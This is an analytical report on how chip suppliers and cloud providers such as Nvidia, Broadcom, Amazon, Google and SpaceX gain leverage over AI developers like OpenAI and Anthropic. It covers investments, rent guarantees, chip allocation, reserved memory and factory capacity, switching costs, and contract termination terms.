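A supplier can pay a developer for new shares, and the developer can spend the money on chips or rented compute, often from the same supplier. If the supplier buys the shares in stages, it owes the later payments only if the developer reaches agreed milestones, such as a sales target. The supplier cannot refuse to pay when the developer has clearly reached a milestone. It has the most leverage when the developer narrowly misses one, because it can then pay anyway or ask for something in return for the payment.

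Poolside, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, negotiated with two chip designers in 2025. Nvidia offered to invest $500 million at once and up to $1 billion if Poolside met fundraising targets, while AMD could offer only $250 million. Both offers came with access to the latest chips. Poolside chose Nvidia and announced that it would use more than 40,000 of its GPUs, as the Wall Street Journal reported in a March 2026 article republished by Mint. The competition helped Poolside get better terms, but part of Nvidia's investment still depended on Poolside raising money from other investors.

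Amazon and Google have also made part of their investment in Anthropic depend on milestones. Both rent compute to Anthropic, so withholding an instalment could leave it with less money to spend on their services. Each also risks Anthropic moving more of its work to the other.

The largest announced investments may never reach the developer in full. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI. But its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that by August 2026 the company had invested only about $50 billion in all the leading AI developers combined. Analysts at New Street Research estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 billion on Nvidia's chips for every $10 billion it received from Nvidia, so the investment would work like a discount of about 29% in exchange for shares.

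### Guaranteeing OpenAI's rent in Ohio

On 17 August 2026, Nvidia announced that it would guarantee part of OpenAI's lease on a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio (Nvidia, 2026). The landlord is SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). SB Energy will build and own the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover some of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion in total.

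The guarantee covers buildings for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, built in nine phases. Nvidia's obligation for each phase generally begins when the lease on it starts, then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia expects the first lease to start in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028, so it would owe nothing under the guarantee if OpenAI failed before that lease starts.

In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Kress put Nvidia's sales at about $40 billion for each gigawatt of its newest systems. At that price, filling the buildings once would bring Nvidia $170 billion, well above the limit on the guarantee. OpenAI would probably replace the chips several times in 20 years.

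If OpenAI stops paying or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must notify Nvidia before ending the lease. Nvidia can then make the missed payments, take over the lease, name another tenant, let the lease end, or have SB Energy look for a new tenant or a buyer. It can also delay its decision for up to a year while covering certain costs. Unless Nvidia takes over the lease, it then owes SB Energy the part of the loss that the guarantee covers. Meanwhile, SB Energy must pursue the tenant's parent company, which has also guaranteed the rent.

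Nvidia cannot withdraw the guarantee at will. The contract lists nine events that end it, including OpenAI obtaining a good credit rating, the provision of a suitable bank guarantee and the lease's twentieth anniversary. Nvidia blacked out three of the nine in the published version. None of the other six would let Nvidia withdraw on the grounds that OpenAI had bought a rival's chips for another site or released a model Nvidia disliked.

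In the contract, OpenAI and SB Energy agreed not to amend the lease without Nvidia's written consent, so Nvidia could object if OpenAI later wanted less space or different terms. It is unclear whether OpenAI could escape the exclusivity by earning a good credit rating, because Nvidia blacked out the text that follows the 20-year requirement.

OpenAI is due to use about 8 gigawatts at the campus, and Nvidia's main leverage is that it alone will decide whether to support the remaining 3.8. This gives OpenAI a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia until it decides. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion. Extending the signed guarantee to the whole campus at the same rate per gigawatt would bring it to about $199 billion, so Nvidia may have postponed much of the difference rather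 than dropped it.

### Promising to rent unsold capacity

Nvidia also supports smaller cloud providers, from which many developers rent computing power. It has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of the rent that some of these providers owe on their data centres over five to seven years. Those providers have set aside $712 million, about a fifth of that sum, to reduce Nvidia's possible loss.

A rent guarantee helps finance a building but not the chips inside it, so Nvidia has begun promising to rent computing capacity that nobody else wants. A data centre executive quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI startups to loosen Big Tech's grip* said this makes it possible to finance both the building and the chips, because the lender knows the chips will earn at least a minimum income.

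Suppose a provider borrows to buy Nvidia chips that could earn $1 billion a year, and Nvidia guarantees $600 million of that revenue. If customers rent only $400 million of capacity, Nvidia pays the missing $200 million and can use the capacity it pays for. If customers rent $900 million, Nvidia pays nothing and receives a share of the $300 million above the minimum. In either case, Nvidia has already been paid for the chips.

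Nvidia had made $36 billion of these promises by the end of July 2026, typically for six years. A provider can take the capacity back from Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price. In a separate 2025 agreement, Nvidia promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of capacity that CoreWeave, one of the largest of these providers, could not sell before April 2032.

These promises commit Nvidia for years, but a provider will need a new promise to build another data centre. Nvidia can then decide which providers grow, and so where developers can find capacity outside the largest cloud companies.

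### Companies that borrow to buy chips for Anthropic

A developer can also use chips that a separate company has bought with borrowed money. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced $35 billion of financing for Anthropic, called Project Big Sky. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, supports the loans with a residual-value guarantee, a promise that the chips will keep at least a stated value. *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (Park, 2026) describes how this lets the investors who are first in line for repayment rely on Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's.

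The guarantee matters if Anthropic stops paying and the chips have lost much of their value. Suppose the investors are still owed $6 billion, the guaranteed value is $5 billion and the chips sell for $3 billion. Broadcom pays $2 billion, and the investors lose the remaining $1 billion.

Broadcom's guarantee covers about 85% of Project Big Sky, or roughly $30 billion. A second financing, Project North Star, was for $63 billion, of which Broadcom guaranteed a little under three-quarters. In total, Broadcom guaranteed about $77 billion of the $98 billion in the two deals.

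Broadcom neither owns the chips nor lends the money, so it has no obvious way to take them from Anthropic while Anthropic pays its rent. But it could refuse to support the next purchase, and Anthropic would then have to pay more, borrow less or find another guarantor.

### The $500 billion plan that had raised nothing

Hindustan Times reports that Broadcom's deal with Anthropic angered Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had been discussing a similar programme with Wall Street for months. In August 2026 Nvidia announced plans with six firms, Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, to mobilise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. By November the plan had provided no money. The firms had signed a document of a few pages that did not commit them to raise anything, and nobody expected the first deal before 2027. Nvidia had described the plan as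 "subject to definitive agreements" when it announced its results.

The main dispute was over how much risk Nvidia would take. Huang said its support would cover at most 25% of a project's cost. For a project the size of Big Sky, a 25% cap would have left lenders with about $26 billion not covered by a supplier, compared with about $5 billion under Broadcom's guarantee. Nvidia argues that its chips make good collateral because so many customers can use them. This evidently did not satisfy lenders, who kept asking Nvidia to cover more than 25%.

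Press reports often add these possible commitments to signed ones. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom* put Nvidia's backstops at up to $230 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gave a total more than twice as large. Nvidia's quarterly report allows a more careful count.

| Reported sum | What it consists of |
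|---|---|
| $230 billion of backstops | $105 billion signed for Ohio, plus $125 billion that Nvidia might provide if the whole $500 billion plan went ahead |
| $500 billion from Wall Street | Preliminary agreements, with no money provided by November 2026 |
| $530 billion of guarantees | $108.5 billion of guarantees, $279 billion of orders for supplies and manufacturing capacity, and about $143 billion of other commitments |

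Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 for reasons unconnected with the financing. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* reports that Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief, and that Harvey Jones became Nvidia's first chairperson. Kress had questioned how Nvidia chose which companies to support and had reportedly halved its first commitment in Ohio. Five days after the resignation, she told investors that Nvidia was examining future guarantees rigorously.

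Shareholders also limit what a supplier can offer. The day after the Wall Street Journal reported the possible $250 billion guarantee, Nvidia's shares fell by 5%, which cut its market value by about as much as the guarantee was worth. A developer can therefore lose its next round of support because the supplier has a new chief executive or nervous investors, even if the supplier demands nothing from it.

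### Loyalty that no contract requires

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026, after interviewing several dozen executives, investors and advisers, that Nvidia's investments did not explicitly require companies to spend the money on its products. But some companies depended so heavily on Nvidia's support that they had "essentially ruled out" using other chips. CoreWeave's executives and advisers had told people at rival chip companies that CoreWeave was reluctant to use non-Nvidia chips for fear of upsetting Nvidia, one of its largest shareholders.

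CoreWeave denied this and said it chose partners based on customer demand and technical performance. Nvidia replied that it invests to help developers and customers innovate faster, and that customers choose its products because they perform better. Some large customers said that changing suppliers was difficult and expensive.

These explanations are compatible, so the effect of the funding is hard to measure: outsiders can't distinguish a company that would have bought Nvidia's chips anyway from one that avoids AMD to protect its funding. The private remarks about CoreWeave are better evidence because they include a reason for the choice, but they come from people who sell competing chips or deal with those who do. If the account is right, Nvidia has leverage without making threats, as an arms supplier does when its customers avoid sales it might oppose.

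Nvidia's investments have clearly not stopped every recipient from using other chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted its money, but OpenAI has also arranged to use chips from Cerebras and designed its own, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon. Both can raise money from many investors, while a smaller company with one main backer has more to fear from disappointing it.

By August 2026 Nvidia was no longer relying only on goodwill. The Ohio contract requires Nvidia equipment, although only at that site. This suggests that Nvidia did not consider informal loyalty enough when it was risking $105 billion on a developer that has its own chips.

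### When the supplier cannot afford to refuse

A supplier that has guaranteed a developer's debts has the same problem as a lender that is already owed a large sum, and it may also lose shares and future sales. Suppose the developer's failure would cost the supplier X in all, and a new loan of L would prevent it with probability p. Ignoring interest, lending is worthwhile when the loss the supplier can expect to avoid, pX, exceeds the expected cost of a wasted loan, (1 − p)L, which means

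p > L / (L + X).

A supplier that stands to lose $5 billion from a developer's failure should make a new $5 billion loan only if the loan has at least an even chance of saving the developer. If the supplier stands to lose $45 billion, a chance above 10% is enough.

How much Nvidia would lose if a developer failed also depends on the market. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia could probably find another tenant for the Ohio campus and lose far less than $105 billion, so it could credibly refuse to help OpenAI further. In a slump, the buildings might stand empty just as Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in developers fell. A developer would then badly need money, but Nvidia would have strong reasons to keep it in business. The developer could not safely exploit this, because it would have to come close to bankruptcy itself.

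Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, faced this problem around 2000. It lent young telecom companies with poor credit the money to buy its products, and guaranteed loans that others made to them. It also promised to buy back equipment that its distributors could not sell. American regulators alleged in 2004 that Lucent had improperly counted sales to these distributors as revenue, and the company settled. After the telecom boom ended, Lucent shrank to about a third of its original workforce, and in 2006 it merged with the French company Alcatel. Hindustan Times calls Lucent's customer financing a major factor in its downfall.

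Lucent had leverage over its borrowers. American courts later found that it had pressed one of them, Winstar, to buy equipment Winstar did not need. Lucent could also refuse to lend, and when it stopped lending to Winstar in 2001, Winstar went bankrupt within weeks. But sales made on credit were worth little if the customer could not pay, and cutting off the credit made the loss certain.

Nvidia is much stronger financially than Lucent was. Its operating profit in the six months to July 2026 was $117 billion, more than it could owe on all its guarantees combined. Kress acknowledged in August that some people would call its support for developers circular financing. Nvidia argues that the developers have real and fast-growing demand, and that other customers could use the chips if a developer failed.

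That defence is convincing as long as demand exceeds supply. But Nvidia expected developers that rely on its financial support to account for roughly a quarter of its business in the following year. If other buyers were waiting, it could refuse one of these developers and sell the chips elsewhere, but refusing all of them at once would put about a quarter of its sales at risk.

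## Buying AI chips: allocation, switching costs and reserved factory capacity

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that demand for its products still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). In a shortage, the seller decides which customers wait, and it can use that decision to reward or punish them without openly refusing anyone.

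### How Nvidia shares out its chips

Jensen Huang described how Nvidia allocates its chips in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Jensen Huang*. Customers first give Nvidia forecasts, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. They then place orders, which Nvidia fills "first in, first out". If a customer's data centre is not ready, Nvidia may serve someone else first. Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and never raises a price it has quoted.

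Nvidia's accounts support the claim about quoted prices. Its component costs rose sharply in 2026, and it expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to 71% or 72% in the following quarter. Kress said this was partly because Nvidia was honouring the prices on existing orders. It planned to revise its prices in the next financial year.

A fixed price makes a place in the queue valuable. Suppose a chip is worth $50,000 to a developer and Nvidia charges $40,000. The developer gains $10,000 on each chip, or $1 billion on an order of 100,000, which it loses if the chips go to someone else. In an auction, competing bids would raise the price until most of that gain disappeared, so the developer would lose much less by going without. Huang says he keeps prices steady so that customers can depend on Nvidia, but the policy also gives them more to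 lose if they upset the company.

The first-in, first-out rule leaves Nvidia considerable freedom, because Nvidia judges which data centres are ready and customers cannot see one another's orders. Nvidia can also choose who gets a new generation of chips first. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia is a large shareholder, regularly receives the latest chips early, according to the Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint.

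Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks Nvidia's Jensen Huang steers chips towards smaller cloud providers to keep Amazon and Google, which design competing chips, from dominating the market. He said this in an interview summarised in 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. Huang rejected a similar description when Dwarkesh Patel put it to him, but also said CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support.

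Nvidia would find it harder to withhold chips from a developer that rents them, because it would have to persuade the developer's cloud providers to stop serving it. A small provider that relies on Nvidia's money might agree, but Amazon would have much less reason to. The largest cloud companies provided $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and Huang said that most of the Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres serve outside customers.

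### Whether buyers fear losing their place

CoreWeave has denied reports that it avoids rival chips for fear of upsetting Nvidia. After Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, an executive at another smaller cloud provider told the news site The Information that the company was now considering Google and AMD chips, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. The executive said it had held back until then for fear of offending Huang. This is better evidence than remarks passed on by competitors because the executive was describing the company's own behaviour, but the account is anonymous.

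The company may soon have had to reconsider, because Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

Much larger companies have also been careful with Nvidia. In September 2025 The Information reported that Amazon and Google told Huang before announcing news about their own AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang before announcing information* explains that both still depended on Nvidia and did not want to surprise him. But the warnings were a small concession, and both companies went on developing the chips.

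Other customers have bought from Nvidia's rivals openly. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison announced "a policy of chip neutrality" in December 2025 but promised to keep buying Nvidia's latest GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Oracle will shop around for AI chips*. Playtech's *Nvidia începe să resimtă efectele plecării lui Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were using AMD's newest systems by November 2026. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that he was not offended when customers tried other chips.

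None of these accounts names a customer that Nvidia moved down the queue for buying elsewhere. The fear could still be justified, since a customer that avoids AMD gives Nvidia nothing to punish. The difference between small and large buyers also makes sense, because Nvidia could replace a minor cloud provider within weeks, but a quarrel with Microsoft would put billions of dollars of sales at risk.

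A shortage can also weaken Nvidia's hold on its customers, because a customer that expects to wait a year anyway has much less to lose by offending Nvidia than one near the front of the queue. Playtech says that difficulty in getting Nvidia's chips was already driving interest in AMD before Huang resigned.

### What competition authorities have examined

US Justice Department officials have looked into whether Nvidia pressured its customers, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October 2026 carried by NDTV. They have also explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. Nvidia declined to comment. The investigation began under President Biden and may not lead to any action.

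Competition authorities worry about such offers because a rival can often compete for only part of a customer's order. The OECD describes how this works with loyalty rebates. Suppose a customer needs 100 chips at $40,000 each and could buy only 20 of them from a rival. Its main supplier offers 10% off everything if the customer buys all 100, for a total of $3.6 million. If the customer buys only 80, it pays full price, or $3.2 million. To match that total, the rival must sell its 20 chips for $400,000, or $20,000 each, which is half the main supplier's list price.

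Priority in a queue could have the same effect without a discount. If buying 20 chips from AMD delayed delivery of the other 80, AMD would have to price its chips low enough to compensate the buyer for the delay.

Authorities find such cases hard to win. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, mainly over loyalty rebates, but the EU's top court finally rejected the rebate findings in 2024. The courts upheld findings that Intel had paid companies to delay products. A case about allocation could be harder still, since Nvidia could say it had withheld chips because the customer's data centre was not ready.

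| Authority | What it has examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Acquisitions, pressure on customers, extra chips for buyers of other products | Investigation under way in late 2026 |
| France | Competition in graphics cards and cloud services | An inquiry that Nvidia describes as continuing |
| European Union | Nvidia's sales, through requests for information | No finding reported |
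| China | Whether Nvidia kept promises made when it bought Mellanox | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 |

Nvidia disclosed the French and European inquiries in its list of business risks, which TipRanks reproduces. The company has also received requests for information from the United States, Britain, China and South Korea.

China's case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, for $6.9 billion. The Chinese regulator had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia supply customers on fair terms and keep its products compatible with other companies' products. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had not fully complied, and said it would investigate further. According to Banker's *Nvidia е нарушила китайския закон срещу монополите, съобщи Пекин на 15 септември* (2025), two people familiar with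 the matter said the regulator had reached this conclusion weeks earlier and published it to strengthen China's position in trade talks with the United States. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how Nvidia treats AI developers.

International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%* reports that the Justice Department is also reviewing whether Nvidia structured its $20 billion deal with Groq to limit antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders instead of buying the company. It says Groq's cloud business remains independent.

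### Reserving factories and memory

A rival with a good chip design still has to get the chip made. It needs a processor from a factory such as TSMC's, high-bandwidth memory, a substrate (the small board under the chip) and the capacity to package these parts together. A shortage of any of these limits how many chips it can sell.

Nvidia reserves these supplies years in advance. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia reported that its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. By 25 October they had reached $390 billion. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

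| When Nvidia expects to pay | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Late October 2026 to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| Following financial year | $203 billion |
| The year after that | $92 billion |
| Later | $26 billion |

The reservations extend to less well-known companies. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), Nvidia has agreed to a deal worth nearly $3 billion with the chip packager Amkor, and the substrate maker Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold.

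Memory has become especially scarce because high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary computer memory of the same capacity. Making more of it leaves manufacturers less silicon for other products. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports quarterly increases in contract prices for ordinary memory that together come to a rise of about 3.4 to 3.8 times over the first three quarters of 2026.

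Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November that memory cost six to seven times more and that even buyers willing to pay might not get it (Sean, 2026, *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*). Micron's first new factory in Idaho will not start production until around mid-2027, and TrendForce (2026) expects the shortage to last through 2028.

Nvidia's size also gets it lower memory prices. Tom's Hardware reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that in 2027 SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for its newest memory, and AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10. At those prices, the memory for a chip with 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) would cost Nvidia about $6,900 to $7,600 and its rivals about $8,500 to $9,400. Rivals could absorb the difference because AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Failing to get memory would be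 worse, since they could not sell the chips without it.

SemiAnalysis also believes that Nvidia gives SK Hynix's parent group preferential access to its AI chips under an informal arrangement. If so, Nvidia is using access to its scarce chips to secure SK Hynix's memory, which is also scarce.

Huang argues that some of the capacity Nvidia reserves would not exist without its orders, because suppliers build factories trusting Nvidia to sell whatever those factories produce. He also expects no bottleneck to last more than two or three years. But new factories can't help competitors until they open, and in the meantime AMD and Google cannot use the wafers Nvidia has reserved. In a March 2026 interview on the same podcast, published by Dwarkesh Patel as *Dylan Patel*, Dylan Patel said that Nvidia had secured its share of TSMC's capacity early and that Google was being squeezed.

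This means a second supplier may have little to offer when a developer most needs it. But the commitments also put Nvidia at risk, because it must pay for the parts whether or not anyone buys the finished chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang worried about this in August 2026. The commitments would make a slump more damaging to Nvidia and make its threats to refuse customers even less credible.

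### What it takes to change chips

AI chips run small programs called kernels, each of which carries out one kind of calculation. A developer that moves to another chip family has to replace the kernels that don't work well there, change how it divides a model among the chips, and then check that the results are still correct. Nvidia's CUDA software comes with a large collection of ready-made kernels, which is why small companies find it hard to leave.

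The largest AI developers write many of their own programs for AI chips. OpenAI uses Triton, a programming language that also works with other companies' chips. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that this must weaken Nvidia's hold on its biggest customers, five of which provided about 60% of its revenue. Huang replied that Nvidia assigns many engineers to the AI labs and that they often make a lab's model run 1.5 to 3 times as fast. A developer that left Nvidia would lose these engineers' help.

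A model's design can suit one kind of chip better than others. Many models are made up of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed its experts to fit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and they run poorly on Google's TPUs. He also says OpenAI's models use a smaller share of their network at a time than Anthropic's, so the two companies' models suit different hardware. A developer can design its next model for new chips, but the model it already sells may remain expensive to run on them.

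Switching chips is usually easier for running models than for training them. Thousands of chips must exchange results at every step of training, so mixing chip families in one job is difficult, and changing them halfway through could waste weeks. But a developer that runs a model for customers can have many separate copies, so it can move a few to another company's chips, see how they perform and then move more.

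Demand for AMD's chips has grown mainly for running models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Rival Chipmakers Reportedly Chip Away At Nvidia Customers Since Jensen Huang's Exit*. Industry executives told The Information that they saw TPUs as a second option rather than a full replacement for Nvidia's chips. But Dylan Patel says Anthropic has done almost all of its initial training on TPUs, so a developer that prepares to use other chips can train leading models on them.

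Huang doubts that switching saves much. He put Nvidia's gross margin at about 70% and the margin on custom chips, such as those Broadcom helps to design, at 65%. A chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for about $33,300 at Nvidia's margin and $28,600 at the custom-chip margin, a saving of 14% if the chips perform equally well. That would save $1.4 billion on a $10 billion order, enough to pay for a great deal of software work, but $1.4 million on a $10 million order, enough to pay a few engineers for a year.

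A start-up may therefore be unable to afford the rewriting, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly struggle to find enough chips. The rewriting is probably getting cheaper, because AI can write kernels and a computer can quickly test whether they are correct and fast. Huang said Nvidia already uses AI heavily for this, and its customers can do the same.

### A developer that gets no new chips

A developer cut off from new chips would fall behind long before its old ones wore out. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If rivals' fleets grew at the same pace and one developer received no new chips, its computing power relative to theirs would fall to 40% of what it was after one year and 16% after two.

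If the developer also loses a fraction f of its chips each year, and rivals' fleets grow by a factor of g, its relative position after t years is

((1 − f) / g)^t.

The table uses g = 2.5 and the earlier rough upper estimate of 9% for yearly chip failures.

| Relative position, compared with the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures alone, if nobody's fleet were growing | 91% | 83% | 75% |
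| No new chips, no failures | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| No new chips, with failures | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| Half the new chips needed to keep up, no failures | 70% | 58% | 53% |

At this pace, five and a half weeks without deliveries would deprive a developer of as much computing power as a year of unrepaired chip failures. Withholding new chips is therefore a much stronger threat than withholding repairs, though neither disables chips that already work.

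The last row is closer to what Nvidia alone could do to a developer that also buys from Google or Amazon. That developer would fall behind quickly at first, then settle at about half its former position, as long as its other suppliers kept increasing their deliveries.

A seller could also harm a developer by delaying deliveries. If every shipment arrived three months late, the developer would have about 80% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, for as long as shipments kept arriving late. With a six-month delay, it would have 63%. The developer might never learn whether the seller had meant to punish it.

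These results depend heavily on how fast rivals grow. If shortages of memory and substrates held growth to 1.5-fold a year, a developer with no new chips would keep 67% of its relative position after one year and 44% after two. The example also assumes that each rival's fleet grows at the same rate as chip sales, which is only roughly right. Sales grew faster than 2.5-fold a year before 2024, so the total stock of chips may still be growing somewhat faster than sales. Finally, the example assumes that the developer cannot rent extra capacity.

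More efficient software would increase the developer's output, but not relative to rivals that make the same improvements. 龙's article reports Dylan Patel's estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 60-fold a year, through better models, software and chips together. Suppose the improvements that work on existing chips account for a fivefold gain. After a year, the developer could produce five times as many answers of today's quality without new chips. Rivals with the same improvements and 2.5 times as many chips could produce 12.5 times the developer's current output, so the developer's output would still be 40% of theirs.

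To keep up through software alone, the developer would have to improve its efficiency 2.5 times as much as its rivals every year. A single discovery that doubled its speed would make up for about nine months without deliveries, provided rivals did not copy it. The developer might also benefit less than its rivals from shared advances, since researchers often design new methods for the newest chips.

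How much this matters depends on the developer's goal. A company that sells a specialised model to satisfied customers could use the efficiency gains to keep serving them for years. A company competing to train the most capable model would probably feel the loss within months.

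## Renting computing power: termination, suspension and suppliers that compete with their customers

A cloud provider can act against an AI developer faster than any other supplier because it controls the machines the developer uses. Its staff can remotely lock the developer out, switch off the servers or disconnect them from the internet. Contracts, courts and the risk of frightening other customers limit how often providers do this.

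A mistake by Google showed how quickly a suspension takes effect. Railway, which runs other companies' software, spends more than $10 million a year with Google Cloud. Railway said an automated action wrongly suspended its account at 22:20 UTC on 19 May 2026, as quoted in Birchtree's *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours*. Google lifted the suspension nine minutes later, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, but Railway needed about eight hours to restore its service fully.

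Railway had spread its customers' work across several clouds, but part of the system that directed traffic to them ran only on Google's. Within about 15 minutes, work on the other clouds became unreachable too. Using several providers therefore protects a developer only if no single provider runs something that all the others depend on.

An AI developer can easily protect its models by keeping copies with another provider. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under half an hour. But the copies are useful only if the developer can find chips to run them on.

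### What standard cloud contracts allow

Small developers that rent from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accept its standard customer agreement (AWS 2026). Large developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret, but they probably start bargaining from the standard terms.

Amazon can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's activity threatens security, could harm other customers or could expose Amazon to legal liability. It can do the same if the customer has not paid or has seriously breached the agreement. These grounds also cover what the customer's users do. A developer with millions of users cannot prevent all misuse of its models, so a provider that wanted to suspend it might find grounds to do so.

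Amazon can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or a government request. After an ordinary termination, a customer that has paid its bills has 30 days to retrieve its data. Customers have no guarantee of this period if Amazon ends the agreement because of a breach or a government request, so a developer that keeps its only copy of a model with Amazon risks losing it.

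Amazon can also raise its standard prices with 30 days' notice, which gives it a milder form of pressure than a cut-off.

Amazon would usually owe little in damages for a wrongful suspension. The agreement excludes claims for lost profits and for the unavailability of the service, and caps other claims at what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. Unless the law overrode these limits, a start-up that had paid Amazon $20 million over that time and lost $100 million in profit because of a wrongful suspension could recover none of that profit and at most $20 million for anything else. Under standard terms, the threat of damages therefore deters a provider much less than it would if customers could claim their full losses.

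Google has similar powers but describes more of the process. Under Google Cloud's *project suspension guidelines*, customers must fix violations immediately, and Google may suspend a project if they do not. Google then stops all the project's work and emails its owner instructions for appealing. After nine months of suspension, Google marks the project for deletion. Appeals help protect against mistakes, but the project stays offline while the customer waits for an answer.

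Contracts also determine who loses capacity in a shortage. A customer that has reserved machines has a claim to them, while one that rents by the hour may find none available when it needs more. Cloud providers sell spare capacity at a discount on condition that they can take it back almost at once; Amazon gives two minutes' warning. A developer can use this capacity for work that it can pause, but would be unwise to rely on it alone to serve paying customers.

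Large developers can negotiate much better protection. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes several of Anthropic's contracts, using the company's draft prospectus for a public share offering.

| Contract | Can the provider end it without a reason? | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's standard terms | Yes | 30 days |
| SpaceX with Anthropic | Yes, after an initial period | 90 days |
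| Google, Amazon and Microsoft with Anthropic | Mostly not | Not applicable |
| Broadcom-related chip leases to Anthropic | No, only after a default | Not applicable |

Anthropic gets this security by promising to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, and it must pay Google the difference if it spends less than it agreed. A non-cancellable commitment therefore makes a sudden cut-off less likely, but it also makes it expensive for the developer to leave a provider it no longer trusts. The commitment also may not prevent the provider from suspending service after a breach.

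### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

Anthropic has less security under its contract with SpaceX than under its other large contracts. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and with it the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. That month Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". On 6 May SpaceX announced that it would lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

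SpaceX competes with Anthropic because it trains the Grok models. But Grok had too few users to use all of Colossus 1's computing power, while Anthropic had more customers than it could serve (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

Musk said he had agreed to the lease after spending time with senior Anthropic staff and being impressed by their efforts to make its Claude models good for humanity. He also wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

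Nobody has shown that the contract contains this condition. Roytburg noted that the companies' announcement did not mention it and that it was unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX described the agreements on 20 May in a filing for its sale of shares. The passage of the filing quoted by Willison (2026) does not mention harm. It states that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

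A right to end the contract on 90 days' notice would let SpaceX leave because it disliked one of Anthropic's products, wanted a higher price or needed the chips, without having to prove that Claude had harmed anyone. A separate clause about harm would add to SpaceX's power only if it let SpaceX act before the 90 days were up or at a time when neither company could otherwise leave.

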